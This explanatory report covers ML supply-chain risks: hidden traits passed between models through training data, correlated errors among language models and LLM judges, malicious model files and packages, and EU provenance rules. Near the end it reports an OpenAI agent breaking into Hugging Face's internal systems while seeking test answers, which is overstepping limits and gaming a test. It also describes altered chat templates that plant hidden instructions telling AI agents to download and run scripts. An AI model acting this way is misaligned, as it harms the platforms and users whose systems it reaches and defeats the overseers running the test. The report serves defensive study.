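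Egan and colleagues could then amplify the change they had found until the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions. This revealed the trait even if no one knew it beforehand. Subtracting the change removed the preference and did little harm to the model's performance on other tasks. They tested only animal preferences in one model, and a developer who has inherited a single dataset can't use their method. The method in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) needs only one trained model, and it identified the trait of nearly every student model they tested.

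Preventing the transfer during training is harder. Kitkana and Arora tried a published defence that at first keeps the student close to its original behaviour, then gradually relaxes this constraint. Digit accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%, because the defence only delayed most of the hidden learning.

### Mistakes in plain sight

A small classifier can also copy a large model's mistakes with nothing hidden in the data, just as classifiers trained on Perspective's labels copy its errors. If a language model labels every text message that contains a parcel-tracking link as spam, a classifier built on BERT-Tiny and trained on those labels will learn to do the same, even though the two models don't share a base model.

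| | Hidden traits | Visible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault is | In patterns across many harmless-looking examples | In wrong labels or bad text |
| Shared base model | Usually needed for a strong effect | Not needed |
| Reading a sample of the data | Unlikely to reveal it | Can reveal it |
| Teacher with a different base | Usually weakens it | Doesn't remove it |

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites studies in which language models matched or beat crowdworkers at labeling data for fairly objective tasks, though other studies found systematic errors. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that small classifiers trained on labels from language models performed worse and gave unstable predictions, especially on complex tasks and rare categories. Filtering the labels and combining several classifiers helped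 only partly.

For most small text classifiers, visible errors are probably a greater danger than hidden traits, because a BERT-type model rarely shares a base with the large model that labels its data. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, for example, learned from Llama's ratings but has a different base. Hidden traits matter more to a developer who fine-tunes an open language model on text from another version of the same model. The developer could switch to a teacher with a different base, but would still have to check a sample of its answers for ordinary mistakes.

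## Whether language models make the same mistakes

A developer who doubts one language model's labels can have another company's model check them, but the check helps little if both models make the same mistakes. Much of the research on whether models share mistakes stems from a question about hiring.

### A better algorithm and worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* describes two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither knows how good the candidates are. Each firm can have its own staff rank them or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives every customer the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

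If both firms buy the list, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With a separate ranking, it would often get that ranking's first choice, because independent rankings often disagree about who is best. A rival with a better ranking also takes better people and leaves a weaker pool. The table shows how these effects can trap both firms. The figures, which are invented, give the average quality of one firm's hire.

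| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 58 | 56 |

Each firm makes a better hire with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Each then averages 56, less than the 56.5 they would average if neither had bought it. If only one firm goes back to relying on its staff, its average falls to 55.5.

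The paper proves that, under two conditions on ranking errors, for any level of staff accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. The losses in its realistic examples are small. In one case with two firms and three candidates, the loss is about 4% of the total value, and in a case with three firms, the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. An algorithm far more accurate than the staff still leaves both firms better off. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

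The paper left open how large the loss could get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that firms choosing for themselves end up with at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and rankings there are. (This Kleinberg is Robert; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the earlier paper.)

The proof takes the people firms would hire in the best arrangement and separates those an earlier firm has already taken, when firms choose for themselves, from those still available. If the people already taken account for at least half of the best total value, the firms' own choices achieve at least half of the best total, because those people have been hired. Otherwise, more than half of the value lies in people who are still available. Firms could then get at least that much, on average, by each switching to the ranking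 it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, their current choices must already achieve at least as much.

The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings are systematically wrong, the loss has no limit. Losing half the value would also be very bad, so the theorem doesn't show that typical losses are small.

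### Failing the same person

Applicants care less about the average hire than about whether every firm turns them down. In symbols, the ratio that Bommasani and colleagues use to measure joint failure is

*H* = (share of people whom all systems fail) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ),

where *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the error rates of the separate systems.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) provides figures from real products. On a speech dataset called DIGIT, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%, so *H* is about 4.9. On AMNIST, an easier speech dataset, all three failed on only about 0.2% of the recordings, but *H* is about 200. As with the ten spam classifiers,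 the ratio is large mainly because the expected rate is so small, so readers need to see the joint failure rate alongside *H*.

Bommasani and colleagues based their finding that shared training data raises this ratio partly on classifiers trained on US census records. The classifiers predicted different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance, and were trained either all on the same people's records or each on a separate random sample of the same size. Error rates hardly differed between the two setups, and in some cases sharing records didn't raise the ratio. The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed near 1, so an audit that compares only groups could miss people whom every classifier fails.

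In the tests of shared base models, classifiers trained from scratch on photographs of faces failed together more than classifiers built on CLIP, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspect that CLIP's broad training kept the classifiers built on it from learning quirks of the face dataset that the from-scratch classifiers all learned. For both images and text, classifiers with a frozen base model failed together more than fully fine-tuned ones, which is consistent with the ImageNet experiments.

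Toups and colleagues also followed nine commercial systems from 2020 to 2022 and found that improvements to a system mostly didn't help the people whom every system had failed. When a system improved, 27% of the mistakes it could have fixed were cases that both of its competitors also got wrong, but such cases made up only 10% of the mistakes it did fix. In one year, Amazon's system for judging the tone of texts fixed 78 cases in one dataset that all three systems had got wrong, and created 78 new ones.

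Toups and colleagues compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs and found that the dermatologists' mistakes coincided even more than the models' did. But how often the dermatologists failed together didn't vary significantly with skin colour. The two models failed together on dark skin 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, and on light skin 1.5 points less often.

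### Wrong answers from 349 models

These systems were fairly narrow classifiers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about general language models, using existing answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. This excludes the many questions on which two good models agree because both are right.

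| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

HELM's questions have four options, so two models that choose at random among the three wrong ones will agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which makes chance agreement rarer. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than they would by chance, and so did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

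Some of this agreement had an obvious cause. When two of Meta's Llama models, one of which was based on an earlier text-only model, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same answer in 99.87% of those cases, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. The models may share an origin that neither company has disclosed, but outsiders can't check.

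On Hugging Face, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same architecture (the design of the network) did so 7.6 points more often. On HELM, the difference for pairs from the same company was 2.2 points.

Accuracy mattered more on HELM. There, the estimated agreement for two models from different companies is about 60% if both have average accuracy. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, it becomes

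0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 ≈ 0.74.

The first two additions are the separate effects of each model's accuracy, and the third is the extra effect when both are accurate. A developer who replaces two mediocre models with two highly accurate ones will see fewer mistakes, but the second model will be less likely to disagree with the first model's remaining mistakes.

In a third test, 20 models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation could come from errors in the human ratings, because if a person underrated a good résumé, every model that rated it correctly would appear to make the same mistake.

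### A model as examiner

Developers often use one language model as a judge to mark the answers of others, since human marking is slow. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the judge's own answers serve as the answer key.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. The judge gets 80 right and a weaker model gets 60. Both are right on the same 55 questions and wrong on the same 15. If they give the same wrong answer to 9 of those 15, which is the average rate on HELM, the judge will give the weaker model 55 + 9 = 64 points. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, on 5 of the 15, the judge would give it 55 + 5 = 60 points, the correct score.

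A better model loses points instead. If it gets 90 of the 100 questions right, including 14 of the 20 the judge gets wrong, both are right on 76 questions and both are wrong on 6. If they agree on wrong answers at the same rate as before, the judge gives the model about 80 points, ten fewer than its true score.

Kim and colleagues found both patterns on HELM. Judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones, and they sometimes greatly overrated models from their own company. The problem resembles the circular tests with Perspective, except that here two models can share mistakes even if neither learned from the other. Kim and colleagues advise researchers to check each pair of judge and model against known correct answers.

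### Twenty firms, one applicant

Suppose 20 firms each interview the best quarter of the applicants. If the firms choose independently, the chance that an applicant gets no interview at all is

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

Suppose each applicant applies to 20 firms, and each firm interviews the 25% it ranks highest. If all 20 firms use the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview. Kim and colleagues simulated this market with their résumé ratings and had the firms use different, randomly chosen language models. About 20% of applicants got no interview. Since 0.75 to the power of 5.6 is about 0.2, 20 applications gave applicants about the same chance of an interview as five or six independent ones would.

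The 0.3% figure comes from firms that choose at random, which nobody would want. All the firms in the simulation had the same job description, and some of the résumés may have been a poor fit for it. If an accountant applies for 20 nursing jobs, 20 rejections don't show that anything went wrong. The gap between 0.3% and 20% therefore includes both justified agreement and shared mistakes, and the simulation doesn't separate them.

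### Why applicants may gain

Getting an interview is also different from getting a job. Peng and Garg (2023) point out in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that if 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs, 500 will go without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Sharing an algorithm changes which applicants get jobs and which jobs they get.

In their model, every firm hires applicants whose estimated quality is above a certain bar. When all firms share one estimate, an applicant who clears the bar at one firm clears it at all of them and can choose their favourite from many offers. When firms make separate estimates, an applicant needs only one high enough to get a job, but may have to accept the job at whichever firm made it. On average, applicants end up in jobs they like better when firms share an estimate.

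Firms do worse with the shared algorithm than with separate estimates, where an applicant's success depends on the highest of many scores. If extreme errors are rare, the highest score separates strong applicants from weak ones much better than any single score does. With enough firms, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, even though the firms share no information. A good applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates gets the same low score at every firm, and loses the most from monoculture.

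Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with 60 applicants and 30 firms. Applicants got the jobs they liked best when every firm used the same language model. With a shared model, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times when firms ranked applicants at random. This smaller advantage helps people who can't apply to many firms. For firms, the most recent models from several companies worked best. Their errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

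*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) uses a similar argument against the claim that monoculture shuts more people out. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and nothing is known about the rankings in advance. If the firms share one ranking, a given candidate comes last and goes without a job in two of the six possible orders. If they use separate rankings, the same candidate goes without a job in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the chance is one in three either way.

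Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of information a better objection. Several algorithms together contain more information than one of them alone, and firms that all use the same algorithm may keep hiring familiar kinds of people and never find out how others would have done. A shared algorithm that combined many different algorithms could do as well as separate ones or better, but they doubt whether anyone could build it in practice.

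The argument about exclusion depends on a fixed number of places, which many classifiers don't have. A spam filter, for example, doesn't have to block a set number of messages. If every filter blocks a bank's genuine warning, no other message gets through in its place. The same is true of a patient whom every diagnostic model misses, so shared mistakes in these classifiers harm some people without benefiting others.

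### Hard questions or shared flaws

Two models with nothing in common can still fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of the questions in a test are easy, and each model gets 5% of them wrong, while the other half are hard and each gets 35% wrong. Each model's overall error rate is 20%, so a simple calculation predicts that both fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. In fact both fail on

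0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.35² ≈ 0.0625,

or about 6.3%, although their errors are independent on each kind of question.

Difficulty can explain agreement on the same wrong answer as well. If one wrong option is tempting, and a model that errs picks it 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time, two unrelated models will agree at a rate of

0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 0.59.

That is almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. They acknowledged that their measure ignores such differences between questions and wrong answers.

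Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty to the calculation. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) They borrowed a method from the study of school and psychological tests, which estimates the probability that model *j* handles item *i* correctly as

P = Φ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong answer could have its own difficulty. They then subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and looked for correlation in what was left.

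The analysis covered 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face, slightly different sets from the ones Kim and colleagues used. When the calculation left out question difficulty, most pairs of models appeared to agree far more often than expected. Accounting for difficulty sharply reduced the estimates of excess agreement, and some became slightly negative, meaning those pairs agreed less often than expected.

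### When all the models are alike

A test that adjusts for question difficulty can't prove that models make mistakes independently when its difficulty estimates come from those same models. If five models from one company all fail the same 100 questions, their answers alone don't show whether the questions are hard or the models share a flaw. If five models from other companies then answer those questions correctly, a shared flaw becomes the better explanation.

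Jo and colleagues found this effect in practice. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models seemed to have no excess agreement, although they probably had a lot in common. The agreement appeared as they added other companies' models. Similarly, among 57 small classifiers that predicted people's incomes from census data, the 40 random forests seemed unrelated until the researchers included other types of classifier. When a set of models is too uniform, researchers using this method can therefore mistake the models' shared flaws for difficulty.

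More complicated calculations don't solve this. Jo and colleagues proved that a statistical model with enough hidden factors can explain any set of results without assuming shared flaws, for instance by treating each pattern of right and wrong answers as its own type of question. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which causes of agreement they consider normal, then check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices.

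Jo and colleagues reached no conclusion about the HELM models, which differ almost only in overall ability and so provide too little variety to tell hard questions from shared flaws. The Hugging Face models formed two groups that didn't correspond to overall accuracy or to strengths in particular subjects. These groups tended to match model families and the people who contributed the models, which the researchers take as evidence of some real monoculture.

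Toups and colleagues had noticed the problem earlier. To explain the joint failures of commercial systems by difficulty alone, they had to assume that about a quarter of the examples were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. Some joint failures also occurred on pictures that nearly all human labellers found clear. The researchers still chose not to correct for difficulty, partly because what is hard for a machine may be easy for a person, and partly because someone suffers the same harm when every system fails them, whatever the reason.

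Whether to correct for difficulty depends on what the measurement is for. A developer who wants to know if a second model will catch the first one's mistakes needs the uncorrected rate, since a mistake that both models make gets through whatever its cause. But if she is considering replacing a shared dataset or base model to make the errors more varied, she needs to know how much of the agreement comes from that component, which is not yet known for HELM.

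### Forecasts with the same errors

Forecasting questions avoid one difficulty with exam questions, because their answers don't exist when people write them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The events had already happened by the time of the test, so the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise. Removing the questions whose answers they had probably seen made little difference to the correlation.

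The correlation overstates how similar the forecasts were. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick random numbers around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If half the questions turn out yes, the outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's guesses have a variance of 0.01. The correlation of their errors is

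0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 0.96,

even though their guesses are unrelated. Real forecasters know something, which changes the figure, but the value for independent forecasts is not zero. Comparing the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect. Spiro also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but they come from earlier research and may not be comparable.

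Spiro then looked for signs that people had begun to copy the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards the models' answers. Their movement towards the truth explained this shift, and Spiro detected no separate influence of the models. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

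### Several classifiers from one dataset

If companies have only one dataset between them, they may still be able to train classifiers that rarely all fail together. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out when this is possible. The simplest method is to split the data into *t* separate parts and train one classifier on each. If a classifier trained on one part has a probability *q* of getting a certain person wrong, the probability that all of them do is

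*qᵗ*.

With *q* = 0.2 and three parts, that is 0.008, or 0.8%. But each classifier learns from only a third of the data, so *q* may rise.

Training several classifiers on the whole dataset helps with only some errors. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights, and an unlucky choice may cause a classifier to misclassify a person. A classifier trained with different random choices may classify that person correctly. But if the dataset is misleading about that person, every classifier is likely to misclassify them.

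Cohen and colleagues proved that repeated training works well with a "replicable" method, which would produce the same classifier from a different sample of data if the random choices stayed the same. Because the particular sample hardly matters with such a method, most errors must come from the random choices. Training again with new choices therefore brings different errors, which is the variety that repeated training aims for.

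No method helps if the data leave out a group entirely. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that deserves loans but looks unusual on paper. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 past applicants contains nobody from this group is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

In that case, every classifier may reject the whole group and still be highly accurate overall. With 5,000 past applicants, the chance falls to about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that more data is the only remedy in such cases, and that the amount needed grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable risk that all the classifiers fail together. Reducing that risk from 1% to 0.01% takes about twice as much data. Collecting examples directly from the missing group would take far less data, but this is possible only if someone knows the group is missing.

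### Selling at the same time

In financial markets, the effects of a shared mistake can also compound. Suppose ten funds use similar models, and all the models rate the same bond as risky on the same morning. The funds sell, the price falls, and the models may treat the lower price as a sign of more risk and recommend further sales. A fund that tests its own model on past prices won't detect this problem, because those prices don't include the effect of nine other funds making the same trade.

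Bommasani and colleagues note that Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US markets regulator, shared their concern about many systems depending on a few base models. The concern is older than language models. Spiro, citing a 2011 paper by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May, writes that banks with the same risk models can look diversified until they all fail at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* quotes two legal scholars who wrote that lenders' increasingly similar methods of judging credit "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

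Those failures involved conventional risk models. The experiments on language models used exam questions, résumés and forecasts, and none had the models trade. Toups and colleagues note that a single company usually can't see the decisions of others, so it may not know about shared failures. A regulator could check for these failures by giving several firms' models the same market data and comparing the trades they recommend.

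## Compromised model files and software packages

In the earlier cases, a faulty component made models give wrong answers. A compromised component can instead attack the computer that runs the model, for example by copying stored passwords, while the model works normally, so an accuracy test won't reveal the attack. A small model is no safer than a large one, because a spam classifier with 4.39 million parameters can load through the same packages as a language model thousands of times larger, and malicious code in those packages has the same access to the computer in both cases.

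### How loading a model can run code

By default, PyTorch saves a model's weights using pickle, Python's general method of storing objects. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a pickle file is basically a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Python follows these instructions when it opens the file, and some of them can call other functions, so opening a file can run code unrelated to the model. Python's documentation warns that pickle "is not secure" and that users should open only files they trust.

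Hugging Face developed a simpler format, safetensors, which contains the weights and a description of how they are arranged, but no code to run. Its loader also rejects files containing anything beyond the listed weights, so nobody can append a hidden program. PyTorch made its own format safer to open. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* explains that from version 2.6 it loads only weights unless the user chooses otherwise. A Debian bug report says that before version 2.10.0, a specially made file could still exploit a flaw in this restricted loader to corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code.

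A safe format protects only the file of weights, but a model on Hugging Face usually comes with other files. In May 2026 someone uploaded a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with a description copied almost word for word from the original. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the script for loading the model contained malware. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though The Hacker News (2026) says the numbers were probably inflated to make it look trustworthy. Popularity is therefore even weaker evidence of trustworthiness here than it was for the stroke data on Kaggle, which had real users.

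The loading software can also have flaws. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image generators, is supposed to run custom code from a model's folder only if the user has agreed to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws that let such code run without that agreement, because the library checked for it at one point and loaded it at another. Version 0.38.0 fixed them on 1 May 2026. The company that found the flaws also reported a similar one in Transformers, the package that loads most small text classifiers. No file format protects against a backdoor in the weights themselves, because they load as ordinary numbers.

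### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. A developer could use it to have several large models label training messages for a small spam classifier. Users install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. It often runs on computers that hold access keys for several AI companies' services, which makes it attractive to thieves.

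The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that checks software for security problems. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically when building and releasing new versions. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses in that process. It didn't specify a version of Trivy, so it ran a compromised one. All the steps shared one environment, and the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM were stored there, so the compromised scanner could read them.

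On 24 March 2026, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. These versions searched users' computers for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's public source code had not changed, so a user who read it before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

The discovery was partly luck. Integrity360, a security company, reports that a bug in the malware crashed a machine at FutureSearch, an AI company, and that the crash led staff there to the bad package at 11:48 UTC. FutureSearch was the first to report the package to PyPI.

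Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible, because PyPI itself blocked the package and because FutureSearch found the malware 69 minutes after the first upload. During that time, users downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been

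1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000

installations in those 152 minutes, so the share that received a bad version was about

119,000 / 258,000 ≈ 46%.

According to PyPI, 40% to 50% of installations fetch the newest version. Many of these are probably automatic, so downloads outnumber the people affected.

Some of those people got LiteLLM automatically when they installed other packages, such as tools for building AI agents. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were safe. The image specifies an exact version of each package, so it never fetched the compromised versions.

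LiteLLM's developers told affected users to replace every password and key on their computers, because deleting the package wouldn't recover the data it had already sent. They compared earlier releases with the source code, published checksums for the clean ones, and released a new version on 30 March. They also separated the steps of their release process and began replacing their permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones.

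If stolen credentials include a developer's publishing keys, the attackers can compromise that developer's packages and collect more keys from their users. Datadog Security Labs traces the same campaign from Trivy through several other companies and services to LiteLLM, and then, on 27 March, to telnyx, a package for telephone services. PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to block the compromised version of telnyx.

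### 42 minutes in April

On 30 April 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a package that handles routine parts of training a model. They were available for 42 minutes. Hopper (2026) writes that their malicious code ran as soon as a training script loaded the package, and that the security company Socket flagged both versions 18 minutes after upload. Users download Lightning about 311,000 times a day. At that average rate, 42 minutes would bring about 9,100 downloads, but fewer would have included a malicious version, since some users request a specific older one.

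Neither bad version had a matching release on GitHub, where Lightning's developers publish its source code. Software could check for a match automatically, but it would need to allow for honest developers who publish in one place before the other. An early report, VPN Central's *Popular Python package lightning hacked in supply chain attack*, said the project was still investigating the cause.

A company's risk from such a short attack depends on how often it installs new versions. If it fetches the newest packages once a day at a random time, it has about a 3% chance (42 / 1,440) of fetching them during a 42-minute attack. If it rebuilds its software every hour, as an automated system might, the chance is 70%. A 152-minute attack would raise these figures to 11% and 100%. Few companies could read a warning and react within 42 minutes, so they need protection already in place.

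### What the intruder reached at Hugging Face

Unlike LiteLLM and Lightning, which are single packages, Hugging Face distributes millions of models and datasets as well as its own software. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and Fortune (2026) reports that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test.

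On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an intruder had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company had found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It had also checked its published packages and found them clean.

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, whose summary appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agent had accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, but it had also read some operational records of search queries.

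The damage could have been much greater. The agent got as far as the systems that manage the source code of Hugging Face, whose Transformers package is installed about as often as LiteLLM. A malicious change to Transformers could have reached developers of models ranging from large language models to small spam classifiers.

The evidence that nothing was altered comes from Hugging Face's own investigation. Users could check this independently only for model files whose checksums they had recorded before the intrusion.

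### Five malicious models in 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders that hold a model and its other files) on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five used GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers.

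In two of the models, a part of the file that loading software ignores contained a Windows program for stealing passwords and spying on the user. The other three were designed to make AI agents download and run a script. All five attacks relied on the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. An altered template can add instructions that the user never sees. Models in the safetensors format also have chat templates, usually in a separate file, so switching to that format would stop the hidden Windows program but not the hidden instructions.

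The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) adds that nobody knows how many computers were infected. Loading one of the models did no harm by itself; the user also had to run a command that the model displayed, or have given an AI agent permission to run commands.

A scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). This method can find suspicious instructions in a template and unexpected data in a file, but not a backdoor in the weights. The scan's count of five faulty models therefore covers only the kinds of fault it looked for.

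A scan also covers only one moment. The two models with the hidden Windows program had harmless templates when their uploader published them on 22 and 24 November. These were replaced with malicious ones on 26 November, the day of the scan. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes 13 other malicious repositories that Hugging Face disabled on 24 November, the day they appeared, so the scan would have missed them. Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, but that day KIberblick found a copy of one of the malicious files, with a matching checksum, still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

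The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%, compared with one in 650,000 in the November scan. A suspicious file may be harmless, though, since many ordinary pickle files use functions that an attacker could also use. The two scans measured different things, and neither gives the true share of malicious models.

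Hugging Face runs its own scans on each upload, but KIberblick notes that its virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. That excludes many large language models. The spam classifier with 4.39 million parameters would take up only about 18 MB at four bytes per parameter, so the scan would cover it. But ordinary virus scans don't detect malicious pickle instructions, and Hugging Face says its separate check for those is "not 100% foolproof". In *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), which presents a competing scanner, Trail of Bits confirmed this by uploading a malicious test file that went undetected.

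### Which precautions would have helped

Developers can protect themselves without having to recognize malware. They can pin versions, which means installing an exact version of a package instead of the newest. A lock file pins every package a program needs, including those that other packages depend on, and records a checksum for each. Developers can also wait a few days before installing anything new, or load models in a virtual machine or container that has no passwords or internet access. The table shows how much each precaution would have helped.

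| Incident | Pinning with checksums | Three-day wait | Isolated loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| PyTorch Lightning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fake Privacy Filter | No | Probably | Yes |
| Models with a hidden Windows program | Only against the later change | Only if each change restarts the wait | Yes |
| Flaws in Diffusers | No, an old version keeps them | No, it delays the repair | Limits the damage |
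| Hugging Face intrusion | Would reveal altered files | No | No |

Pinning would have protected LiteLLM's users, and pinning Trivy would probably have protected LiteLLM itself. But pinning works only if the chosen version is safe. Someone who downloaded one of the two GGUF models on 24 November and recorded its checksum would have avoided the malicious template but kept a file that contained the Windows program. Signed models and bills of materials can help show who made a file and what went into it, but they don't prove that it is harmless.

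Waiting three days would have avoided both bad packages, since PyPI blocked them within hours. If everyone waited, however, fewer users would discover malware by chance, as FutureSearch did. Security companies partly make up for this by scanning new uploads, and Socket detected the bad Lightning package in 18 minutes. Waiting also delays fixes for flaws like the ones in Diffusers. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a scan for known flaws, and some update tools exempt security fixes from the wait by default.

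Isolation is the only one of these precautions that helps against malicious code nobody has found yet, but it doesn't suit every program. LiteLLM needs internet access and keys to contact AI companies, so isolation could protect only the other credentials on the computer. A small spam classifier needs neither once its files are in place, and it can run on an ordinary processor, so its developer can easily load it in a container with no network connection. The developer should also train it that way if the data are already on the machine.

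## Records of where data and models came from

A lock file records the exact version of each package a developer has installed, but not who labelled a dataset or which web pages a base model was trained on. Developers depend on other people to record that information, and those records may not exist. The European Union's 2024 AI Act now requires some of those people to keep them.

### What makers of general-purpose models must publish

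The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the current text of the duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is whoever puts such a model on the EU market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform businesses that want to build the model into their products, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is among the most advanced. A developer who downloads an open-source base model may therefore get only the public summary.

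The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary. Under "model dependencies", the provider names any general-purpose model it started from and links to that model's summary. The provider also names the large public datasets it used, its web crawlers, and any models on the market whose outputs it trained on, and states whether it trained on its users' data. It lists the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from them. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

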